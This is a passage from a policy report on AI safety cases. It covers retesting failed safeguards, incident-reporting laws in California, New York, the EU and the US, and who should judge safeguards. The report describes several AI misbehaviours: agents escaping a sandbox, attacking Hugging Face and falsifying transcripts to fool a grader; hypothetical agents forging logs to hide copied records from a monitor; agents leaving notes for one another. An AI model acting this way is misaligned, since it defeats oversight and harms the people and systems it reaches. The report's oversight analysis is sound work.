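| Claim in the safety case | Status on June 11 | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|
| The monitoring system flags at least 95% of prohibited actions, whichever tool the agent uses | False for the database tool. The April test still supports it for the other tools | A repaired connection and a new test |
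| Staff can respond to a prohibited action within an hour | Unsupported for the database tool, because staff wait for an alert | The same repair and test |
| The agent rarely attempts prohibited actions | Unsupported, because the company counted attempts by counting alerts | A search of the database's own log for the 23 days |
| The block refuses every attempt to delete a protected file | Unaffected | Nothing |

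The claim about the agent's attempts is the easiest to overlook. For 23 days the monitor couldn't see what the agent did in the database, so the low number of alerts was weaker evidence of good behavior than it seemed. The search could restore support for this claim before anyone repairs the connection, because the database keeps its own log.

The safety case's top claim, that the agent won't lose or expose customer records, is also unsupported while the agent can use the database. If the company removes that access, it can keep the agent running under a narrower claim. This is better than keeping the old claim with a note that a fix is coming.

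The April test is still valid evidence about the other tools because neither the monitor nor their connections have changed since. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes recording such dependencies in advance by attaching to each piece of evidence the exact configuration it came from, an expiry date and a list of what it depends on. A change would then invalidate only the evidence it affects. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has tested whether this improves decisions. The method also works only if the list is complete. In this example, the company would have had to think to list the database connection before it broke.

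### Retesting after a fix

A listed company that has reported a material weakness can ask its auditor to report on whether the weakness still exists. The PCAOB standard for this work, *AS 6115*, is a good model for retesting AI safeguards because it rules out several easy ways to declare a problem solved.

Management must first state a control objective that would eliminate the weakness if achieved, and the auditor must agree that it would. Both must then use the same criteria as in the company's last annual assessment. By this standard, the company with the coding agent can't restore its claim by lowering the required detection rate from 95 to 85 percent. It may have good reasons to consider 95 percent too strict, but the record should then show that the claim changed, not that the safeguard recovered.

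The auditor has to test the design and operation of every control the objective needs, including older ones that passed before. For the monitoring system, the fix repairs the connection and adds an alarm that compares the database's log with the monitor's and sounds if any action is missing. The alarm addresses the engineer's dissent. A reviewer could check the design by asking whether the alarm would reveal a broken connection soon enough, and then test its operation by cutting the connection.

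The tests must also cover a long enough period. The PCAOB says that auditors can generally test a daily control in less time than a company-wide one, and can usually test controls over year-end accounts only at the end of a reporting period. The database connection is in constant use, so two weeks may be enough. From June 16 to June 29, the agent works on a copy of the database, and all 5,204 of its database actions reach the monitor. Testers also send 153 new prohibited actions, including 59 through the database tool. Before the test, they decided to allow up to three misses overall and none through the database tool. The monitor misses two actions, both sent through other tools, so the system passes.

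The new actions matter because the monitor's success with the original six helped identify the cause. Using those six again as proof of the repair would count the same evidence twice, and the engineers might have adjusted the system to catch them in particular.

The PCAOB allows the auditor to give only two opinions, either that the material weakness exists or that it no longer exists. If anything restricts the auditor's work, they must decline to give an opinion or withdraw. An AI reviewer who can't see the monitor's logs should likewise give no verdict, because readers would probably remember a verdict of "passed with reservations" as a pass.

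The opinion covers one weakness on one date. The company's new entry would read "The weakness reported on June 11 no longer exists as of June 30", which gives no assurance about the block or about how the monitor will perform in August. The June 11 verdict also stays in the record, because a later repair doesn't change the fact that the system failed in May.

Some weaknesses are too broad for this kind of retest. The PCAOB says a weakness probably belongs in the full annual audit if it affects so many objectives that management and the auditor have trouble listing them. If the company had found that staff routinely ignored alerts, it would need to review every claim that relies on a person responding to alerts, and one successful test of the monitor wouldn't be enough.

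### Keeping the safety case current

The company discovered the broken connection only because an engineer happened to read a log. A routine check after the May 12 update would have been better. Lee and colleagues offer a template for such checks, whose top claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer supports the claim with a formal procedure for changes, a comparison with the previous version, and safety indicators that stay within preset limits. The evidence includes timestamps and links to earlier versions. If the company had needed to support this claim on May 12, it would have had a reason to test the database tool that day.

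One line of the template requires the developer to show "no statistically significant degradation" from the previous version. A small test rarely finds a significant difference even when there is one, so a developer who tests less is more likely to meet this requirement. Lee and colleagues use a better requirement in another template, one for comparing an AI system with an existing alternative. That template requires the developer to show with stated confidence that the new system is worse by no more than a set margin, which is hard to do with a small test.

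Barrett and colleagues recommend that every AI safety case list the events that trigger a reassessment, such as a model update or a jump in capabilities, and the conditions under which the case stops being valid. They also recommend a process for using near misses to update the risk assessment. Without such mechanisms, they warn, a safety case "degrades silently" as the system and its surroundings change. They criticized Google DeepMind's safety case for extending to "immediate successors" within four months without tying that limit to anything measurable.

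A separate finding record makes these updates easier. Because each record includes the claim it bears on, the company can list all open findings under a claim before renewing it. Many inconclusive results under one claim are a good reason for a larger test, even if no single result amounts to a failure.

### Is it worth the paperwork?

Engineers could object that nine fields are too many to fill in when an agent is misbehaving and somebody needs to act. A busy developer may also see thousands of alerts a week. Reviews also take a lot of effort, and three months of outside work on DeepMind's safety case covered only one round of comments.

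Separating the fields should speed up the first report, because staff can send the observation before they know the cause. GAO allows auditors to issue interim reports on significant matters so that officials can take corrective action before the final report. In the invented case, the company removed the agent's database access a week before it understood what had happened, because stopping harm requires only a reasonable suspicion.

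The objection is stronger for routine events. GAO accepts that a finding doesn't always need all four elements, and that the condition alone is enough if the audit set out only to describe the current situation. When the block refuses a deletion, a short entry will do:

> June 8, 14:02. Agent tried to delete a protected file. Block refused. Block version 2.

Software can write most such entries automatically, but someone still has to count them, because 50 refused deletions in a week could undermine the claim that the agent rarely attempts deletions.

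A full record is worth the time if a safeguard failed to act when it was needed or was off when it should have been on, if the event casts doubt on a claim in the safety case, or if people disagree about what happened. Any fields left empty need a deadline. Without one, a finding can stay at "cause unknown, no verdict yet" indefinitely while the agent keeps running under a claim that nobody has checked.

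## Must an incident be reported before anyone knows what failed?

A developer usually doesn't have to know what failed before it reports an AI incident. None of the main current rules makes reporting conditional on a finding that a safeguard failed. Some define a reportable incident by the harm, others by what the model did, and others by a mix of the two. As a result, the same incident, with its cause unknown and no verdict yet, may have to be reported to the government within days under one rule and not at all under another.

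### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, known as SB 53, has since January 2026 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident". A California State Assembly analysis of the bill lists four kinds:

1. unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury
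2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
3. loss of control of a model, causing death or injury
4. a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring

The first three require harm. The fourth covers deceptive conduct, but only if it occurs "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

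A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the report must include the date, a short and plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer can provide all of this without knowing which safeguard failed.

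The fourth kind still requires a judgment about the model's purpose. A log can show that an agent changed an entry, but investigators must infer whether it did so to subvert monitoring, and that takes time. Anthropic took almost six weeks to revise its first account of what its models had believed when they attacked real systems.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 listed a model acting autonomously, without a user's request, as one kind of safety incident and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls as another. Each counted only if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals that text and adopts California's four kinds of incident almost word for word. The governor signed it on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January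 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. From then on, neither a model that acts on its own without deceiving its developer nor a control that simply breaks will be reportable in New York unless serious harm follows.

New York did keep a shorter deadline. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has. The governor's memo on the planned amendments, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), mentioned only a determination. Under that version, a developer could have put off reporting indefinitely by never deciding whether an incident had occurred. The final text also lets the developer amend its report later and preserves its right to argue that somebody or something else was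 responsible for the harm.

### When a test draws out something else

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads SB 53 as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running when its models attacked Hugging Face. The law's wording is narrower, excluding only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which is deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* stresses that nobody instructed the agents to target Hugging Face and that they got around controls meant to isolate them. On the natural reading, the exclusion doesn't apply if a hacking test unexpectedly elicits deception of the developer.

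The event would still have to meet the other conditions. Getting out through a software flaw isn't deception in itself. Falsifying transcripts comes closer, since the agents did it to mislead a grader, but it is debatable whether a grader is part of the developer's "controls or monitoring". Someone would then have to show that the falsified transcripts materially increased the risk of a disaster on the scale the law describes, which is probably the hardest condition to meet.

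Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Any of these conditions could have led him to that conclusion. METR published its evidence of falsified transcripts later that month, so the state took its position before the best public evidence was available on the one kind of incident that doesn't require harm.

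In one hypothetical case, a frontier developer tests how well its coding agent handles billing work, and the agent forges a log entry to hide from the monitor that it has copied customer records. The exclusion doesn't apply because the developer wasn't looking for deception, but copying one company's billing records falls far short of a catastrophe, so the event probably isn't reportable. In a second hypothetical case, the developer tests whether the agent will forge logs, and the agent forges them so well that it reaches the open internet. This event is more serious, but the exclusion seems to cover it until someone is hurt.

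The exclusion for behavior that testers set out to elicit is reasonable, because a developer that looks for deception should expect to find some, and making every finding reportable would penalize the most careful testers. But the exclusion would work better if it covered only behavior confined to the test, so that anything reaching a real system was reportable even if testers had meant to elicit it. Developers should also date their test plans, because otherwise it's too easy to decide afterwards that the test was designed to elicit exactly what happened.

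### The European rules

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm that results. The definition covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 sets the deadlines for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

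So the Act does require some judgment about the causal link between the system and the harm. Suppose a hospital's triage model ranks a patient as low priority and he dies waiting. The model's supplier has to consider whether the ranking contributed to his death, but doesn't have to know whether the training data, the human reviewer or an alarm was at fault.

The Act also forbids the provider from changing the system before informing the authorities if the change could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is sensible because engineers often want to fix a problem immediately, and a fix can destroy the evidence of what was wrong.

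Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models sets reporting deadlines of two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms, counted from when the developer learns of the model's involvement. Reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report. The analysis of root causes, including any safeguards that failed or were circumvented, can follow in a later report.

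A reporting deadline of this kind can start running late. OpenAI had the records that could explain the harm, but it didn't connect the attack to its own test until days after Hugging Face knew about the harm.

### Attempts and uninstructed acts

The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced in Congress in June 2026, would require reports much earlier in the chain of events. Companies would have seven days to notify the Commerce Department. Reportable incidents would include models attempting to evade human oversight or bypass safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). Of these rules, the bill comes closest to a standard based purely on observed behavior, because an attempt counts even if the safeguard stops it.

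In October, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA took a similar approach in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance for organizations that train and evaluate AI agents. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies (explicit or implicit), controls or security measures. "SI" is short for super intelligence, the administration's term for AI. An incident need not involve harm or deception.

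This definition covers incidents that the state laws do not. The agent at the UK AI Security Institute that tried to get malicious code into a public software project did not break through any barrier, but it violated an implicit policy on the scope of its task.

The term "uninstructed" is hard to apply because the agencies define it as not directed by the operator or by "any adversarial source". An agent that copies customer records unprompted meets this definition, but one that does so because of instructions hidden in a web page does not. The two acts may look identical in the logs until someone reads everything the agent read beforehand. The definition was meant to describe conduct but also depends on cause, so a team following it should treat an act as uninstructed until the team finds an instruction.

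| Rule | What makes an event reportable | What the developer must judge first | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Harm, or deception that subverts controls and shows increased catastrophic risk | Whether the model contributed to the harm, or why it deceived | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | The same | The same, to the level of reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
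| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious harm or breach of fundamental rights | Whether the system probably led to it | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm or cybersecurity breach | Whether the model may have been involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (US bill) | Listed events, including attempts to evade oversight | What the model was attempting | 7 days |
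| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | Significant uninstructed acts that compromise policies or controls | Whether anyone instructed the act | Voluntary |

### Adverse events and adverse reactions

Drug regulators have long distinguished adverse events from adverse reactions. Under the international definitions, an adverse event is any untoward medical occurrence in a patient who has received a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. It counts as an adverse reaction only if there is at least a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it.

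Suppose a woman in a trial of a blood pressure drug falls and breaks her hip. The fall is an adverse event. The drug may have made her dizzy, or she may have tripped on a rug, and her doctor can't tell which from one fall. If 30 patients on the drug fall and only 10 do in an equally large placebo group, the company has evidence that the drug contributes to falls, which none of the doctors could have found alone. It has that evidence only if the doctors reported falls they couldn't explain.

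In American trials the two categories also determine who reports to whom. The doctor running a trial site must tell the company about serious adverse events immediately, whether or not she thinks the drug was responsible. The company decides which are suspected reactions and reports those that are both serious and unexpected to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days, or seven if they were fatal or life-threatening. Under the FDA's rules, such a report isn't an admission that the drug caused the event.

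The FDA adopted this filter after trying a looser one. Companies had been sending it many individual reports of events that the drug had probably not caused, such as heart attacks among elderly patients, so in 2010 it tightened the rule to require some evidence of a causal link. A regulator that required reports of every odd act by an AI agent could face the same problem. But the FDA could filter reports safely because trial doctors, who are outside the company, still had to pass on the events they saw. AI has no counterpart to these doctors, so the developer both collects the events and decides which ones to report.

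Hospital reporting in California is another model. Hospitals must report certain serious events, many of which end in death or disability, and the state must then investigate (California Department of Public Health, *Adverse Events Reporting*, 2020), so the hospital doesn't make the final judgment about what caused the event.

### Facts first in accident reports

Aviation accident reports also separate what happened from why it happened, within a single document. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, divides an accident report into four parts: factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. Investigators should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year. In the preliminary report, they might write that the left engine lost power 40 seconds after takeoff and that the crew shut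 down the right one. Their analysis of why the crew shut down the wrong engine would come months later, in the final report.

United States law enforces this separation. A court hearing a claim for damages can admit the investigators' factual accounts, but not the part of a National Transportation Safety Board report that determines the probable cause. Annex 13 keeps blame out of investigations because their only purpose is to prevent accidents. Witnesses may speak more freely if the board's conclusions can't be used to sue them.

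An airline also has to notify the safety board immediately of certain events even when nobody is hurt, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, and to preserve the wreckage and recorders until investigators take charge of them. One purpose of prompt notice is to secure the evidence. The American AI laws are weak on preserving evidence. New York's reporting section doesn't require developers to keep the logs of an incident, although the law elsewhere requires them to keep unredacted copies of documents they publish. The federal guidance recommends collecting and retaining evidence, but it is voluntary.

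In one respect, the comparison with aviation makes AI incident reporting look easier than it is. An aircraft accident is hard to miss and leaves physical wreckage, whereas an AI incident may consist of a few log lines among millions. Choosing which lines go into the factual part of the report already requires judgment, and the developer makes that judgment alone.

The 2025 state report that gave California's SB 53 its "trust but verify" approach suggested a public registry of AI incidents similar to those in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. California instead set up a confidential system for reporting incidents. The first public summary of the reports is due on January 1, 2027.

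### Why report on observation alone

The obvious reason to report an incident before finding its cause is speed. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) warns that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong, and advises every operator to have a plan for containing the system in the meantime. By the same reasoning, operators should warn others who run similar systems before they know the cause.

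The summer's events give a rough idea of how much warning different reporting deadlines would provide. OpenAI's staff learned of the agents' message board on June 27, and the attack on Hugging Face lasted until July 13. If the message board had been reportable, a 72-hour rule would have required OpenAI to notify a regulator by June 30 and a seven-day rule by July 4, both before any agent got out. A 15-day rule would have allowed OpenAI to wait until July 12. It is unclear whether a regulator would have done more with the warning than OpenAI's own staff did.

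A stronger argument is that a rule covering only safeguard failures would let a developer first decide whether a safeguard had failed, the question on which it has the most to lose. The UK AI Security Institute might have had nothing to report under such a rule, because no barrier failed there. Anthropic changed its verdict on its own incidents, but both verdicts were about the same acts, which it could have reported on the first day.

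Early reports also let a regulator compare incidents across developers. If an agent leaves notes for other agents, one company may dismiss the behavior as a quirk, but a regulator that receives four such reports in a month has reason to ask questions.

### What early reporting costs

California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law isn't intended to make AI companies report every security breach. The concern about too many reports is legitimate. If every time a coding agent tried to delete something and was refused counted as an attempt to bypass a safeguard, the Commerce Department would receive more reports than it could read, and important ones could go unread. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) lists how to triage incident information among the choices California still has to make.

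The objection that reporting could cause alarm is weaker, because alarm depends more on publication than on reporting. New York exempts incident reports from its public records law and, starting in 2028, will publish only anonymized, combined information. As a result, outsiders learn little. Companies whose systems an agent has attacked can't wait for an annual summary, so they need to be notified directly. The federal guidance treats this as a separate practice from notifying the government.

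The hardest problem with starting the clock at discovery is that it gives companies an incentive not to look. A company that never searches discovers nothing to report, so it never breaks the rule. Anthropic found its first three incidents only because it chose to look. New York's "reasonable belief" standard covers a developer that ignores what it knows, but not one that deliberately avoids finding out. Making reports less risky to file would help. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) proposes a de-identified channel through which engineers could share details without fear of repercussions. Lawmakers could also copy the FDA's statement that a report is not an admission.

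Not all developers resist stricter rules. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The following month, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

### The rule each side's argument supports

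The argument for reporting quickly supports requiring a short factual notice within about three days whenever a model acts on a real system outside its permitted scope. The notice would describe the act, the system the model reached and the safeguards that were supposed to be on, but the developer could leave the cause blank. The requirement wouldn't depend on harm or deception, since either can take weeks to establish.

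The risk of too many minor reports justifies a reporting threshold, but it doesn't justify waiting until the cause is known. Developers can report acts that a safeguard stopped, or that happened only in a test, as a periodic total. New York already requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and the total could go there. A refused deletion, for example, would add one to the count. The state could still learn something from a rising count if the developer also reported how many runs it had checked.

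These two rules are compatible, and together they resemble drug regulators' system, with broad collection near the event and a narrower set of urgent reports. A follow-up report on the cause would come later, with its own deadline so that the cause isn't left as "unknown" indefinitely.

Neither rule addresses developers that don't look for incidents. A reporting duty therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor, and a regulator needs to be able to ask how many transcripts the developer searched, what the search could detect, and which runs it left out.

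## Who is entitled to make the pass or fail call?

A pass or fail call on a safeguard involves three jobs: measuring what the safeguard did, judging whether that meets the criterion, and deciding what happens next. No single party should do all three. In the invented case of the coding agent, testers counted 52 flagged actions out of 60, and the head of safety recorded a fail and cut off the agent's access to the database. This went well because the head of safety was willing to fail the company's own monitor. Older fields try not to depend on that willingness, so they have people who didn't build or run the safeguard judge it, and they leave the decision to people who will answer for the consequences.

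Frontier AI developers still do most of the judging of their own models. Outside evaluators now check some of it, but the developer decides whether to release a model and often how much of the evidence the public can see.

### How other fields divide the work

Product certification most explicitly separates testing from the pass or fail decision. ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for checking things against requirements, treats testing, reviewing the results and deciding as separate steps. ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for organizations that certify products, requires them to give the final decision to someone who took no part in the evaluation.

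Suppose a laboratory boils an electric kettle 500 times and finds that the handle never gets hotter than 48°C. The engineer who ran the test reports the temperature, and a colleague who wasn't involved decides whether the kettle should be certified. The colleague doesn't have a week of laboratory work to defend, so they may be quicker to ask why nobody tested the kettle half full. A certification body can hire an outside laboratory to do the testing, but it stays responsible for the decision.

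US federal agencies separate the assessment of a safeguard from the decision to accept its weaknesses. Under NIST SP 800-53A, the government's guide to assessing security and privacy controls, an assessor marks each item "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". A senior official, called the authorizing official, then decides whether the agency may run the system. The official can accept the risk of a weak control, for example by letting a payroll system run until spring while staff replace its outdated login software. The assessor's finding doesn't change, and a named person is now responsible for the decision to run the system with a known weakness.

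An assessor may also mark an item "other than satisfied" because they lacked enough information to reach a conclusion. Anyone who counts these marks as failures will overstate how many controls are deficient.

In a US financial audit, management and the auditor each assess the same controls. The PCAOB requires management to state in writing that it did not base its assessment on the auditor's procedures, so a company can't just copy the auditor's answer. If the auditor finds a material weakness that management left out, the auditor must say so in its report, and investors can then compare the two assessments. If management refuses to sign the required written statements, that counts as restricting the audit, and the auditor has to withdraw or decline to give an opinion.

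In the British nuclear industry, the company that holds the site license writes and owns the safety case. The regulator, ONR, examines it and decides whether to permit the activity. The licensee remains responsible after ONR gives permission, so it can't defend an unsafe reactor by saying that ONR agreed to it. Licensees must also have a nuclear safety committee to advise them. A licensee may reject the committee's advice, but must tell ONR and explain why.

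| Field | Who measures? | Who judges? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product certification | Evaluators or an outside laboratory | Someone at the certification body who did not do the evaluation | The certification body grants or refuses the certificate |
| US federal security | Assessor | Assessor | Authorizing official |
| US financial audit | Management and the auditor, separately | Management and the auditor, separately | Management decides what to fix, and investors decide whether to stay |
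| British nuclear safety | Licensee | Licensee, with the regulator examining its case | The regulator permits, and the licensee remains responsible |

### What entitles someone to judge or decide?

Each of these arrangements guards against a different way of getting the call wrong. Together they suggest that whoever makes the call needs competence, access, independence, authority and accountability for errors.

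Competence and independence can't make up for each other. The PCAOB tells auditors to assess both when they consider relying on someone else's work, and not to use the work of anyone who lacks either. The engineer who built the monitor may understand it better than anyone and still be the wrong person to decide whether it passes, and an honest lawyer who can't read its logs would be no better. Auditors also have to do more of the work themselves when the control is riskier.

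Even a competent, independent reviewer can reach only a qualified conclusion without access to the non-public data. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined Anthropic's conclusion that its model had not reached the company's CB-2 threshold for chemical and biological risk. The reviewers agreed that it probably hadn't, but they found that Anthropic relied largely on subjective evidence. They called for an independent check, at minimum by a third party that could see all the non-public data and ask follow-up questions.

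Authority separates a decision from advice. A federal assessor can write "other than satisfied" throughout a report, but only the authorizing official can keep the system switched off. People who are personally answerable for wrongly passing a safeguard also have more reason to be careful and to ask awkward questions, even late in a review. Wayne Gray, the auditor who underrated the weakness at Magnum Hunter, lost his right to practice before the SEC.

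A person who judges a safeguard mainly needs competence, access and independence. A person who decides whether to run the system must have authority, answer for the result, and understand the judgment well enough to use it.

Access and independence often conflict because the people who can see everything are usually employees. One way to address this is to embed outsiders in the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was starting to get employee-like access. It also said that evaluators need expertise in frontier models, and that they shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Even evaluators who meet these conditions may adopt the company's assumptions after working in its offices for a year.

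Access also makes the evaluator a target for attackers. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a developer still has a legitimate reason to ask how an evaluator will protect what it learns.

### Who has the best claim?

The developer has a strong claim to decide how to respond to a problem, but a weak claim to judge whether its own safeguard failed. Its engineers know the system best and can shut it down in minutes, while an outsider may not hear of a problem for weeks. The developer also created the risk, so it ought to carry the responsibility. But it has to pay for the delay if it fails its own safeguard, which gives it a reason to pass it. Anthropic did revise its verdict on its own incidents to one less favorable to its models,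 which shows that a developer can judge against its own interest. However, the public waited almost six weeks for that revision, which depended on Anthropic's willingness to look again.

It is often unclear who inside the company decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive role dedicated to risk, and seven developers scored zero on internal audit. The scores reflect what the companies had written down, so some may have clearer arrangements in private, but outsiders can't hold someone to account for a release if they don't know who approved it.

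Within a company, only the board of directors can overrule the chief executive. Its outside members didn't build the safeguard and haven't promised customers a launch date. But they see mostly what managers show them, and few can probably assess a monitor themselves. They also owe their duties mainly to the company, though many of the people at risk are outside it. The board is probably more useful for making sure that someone independent judges the safeguard and that managers act on the judgment. Someone has to check the board's work too, and an auditor who concludes that the audit committee's oversight is ineffective must tell the full board in writing.

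Professional audit firms have spent decades developing rules about evidence and conflicts of interest, and their members can lose their licenses. They also have enough staff to examine several large companies at once. But clients choose and pay their auditors, and experience with ordinary controls doesn't show how an AI model behaves when it detects signs of a test. Anthropic has engaged Accenture, a consulting firm, and SecureBio, which specializes in biosecurity. Combining different skills is sensible, provided that somebody is responsible for the parts of the safety case that neither organization covers.

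A specialist nonprofit such as METR can offer more relevant expertise. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported similar results from three weeks at OpenAI. METR doesn't accept cash from AI companies for its services.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also accepts free use of the companies' models, which has a cash value. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place in banks. Gyges replies that a bank supervisor works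 for the state and that the bank can't ask the supervisor to leave.

The reply about bank supervisors is right, and would be even if everyone at METR were impartial. The complaint about staff may become less important, since METR said in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The social ties are harder to weigh. They haven't stopped METR from publishing serious criticism of Anthropic, but nobody can know whether strangers would have been harsher. An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explained that METR had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight.

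A state institute has no product to sell and can compare models from several developers. The UK AI Security Institute set a useful example by seeking outside review after its own agents acted against real systems. Although evaluating AI is its profession, it was the operator in that case, and an evaluator that may be independent of Anthropic's monitor is not independent of its own. A state institute that tests models by agreement also has METR's problem, because a developer can withdraw its agreement.

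Only a regulator can stop a developer that wants to go ahead. It answers to legislators and courts, which gives the people exposed to the risk at least an indirect say. That is a strong reason to give it the final decision on the most dangerous systems, because a developer collects most of the profit from a release while other people may bear most of the harm. But a regulator of frontier AI would have to get most of its information from the developers and a few evaluators, whereas ONR can question a reactor's designers because engineers have run reactors for decades. Official approval might also reassure people more than the evidence justifies. The incident laws in California and New York don't settle who should decide, because they require reports to the state but don't give it the power to grant or refuse a license.

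Some researchers doubt that anyone is ready to give verdicts. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, would rather have outsiders form hypotheses and gather evidence, as scientists do, than check boxes in a safety case. This is persuasive for broad claims, such as that a model has no dangerous goals, but less persuasive for a safeguard that must block every deletion. A competent outsider could pass or fail that safeguard today, and several of the safeguards in the 2026 incidents were closer to it than to a broad claim about the model's goals.

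### When METR disagreed with Anthropic

An outside reviewer can find weaknesses in a safety argument even when the developer keeps the decision, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show. In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted version of the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed with Anthropic's overall risk conclusion, but found that several supporting claims were weak and needed more analysis and experiments.

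METR also reviewed a revised version of the report and expected the public version to change accordingly. It advised readers to rely on its review of the original. This is good practice, because a reader who sees only the review of a corrected document can't tell what needed correcting. The review improved the argument but came too late to affect the release, because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks.

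METR reached a harsher verdict in May, concluding that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Part of the evidence came from a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely, a possibility that Anthropic's argument did not cover.

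METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. In Assurance 2.0's terms, Anthropic's claim was unsupported as written. A complete summary would need to report both that Anthropic's argument failed and that METR agreed with the conclusion.

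Anthropic again planned changes to the report, and METR published a second review to cover them. The report also relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, some of which METR had seen. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

By the autumn, the dispute was about whether AI had crossed the threshold of doubling the speed of Anthropic's research. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version that METR read was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor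 of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR was right about the wording. A laboratory using a guard band wouldn't report a pass for an uncertain measurement of 1.97 against a limit of 2. The public sentence stated Anthropic's verdict but omitted the uncertainty readers needed to assess it.

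METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. Its stated reason was what it expected of future models, not what it had observed in current ones. METR may have influenced the timing, but Anthropic decided when to make the announcement and on what grounds.

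### Who can check the evaluator?

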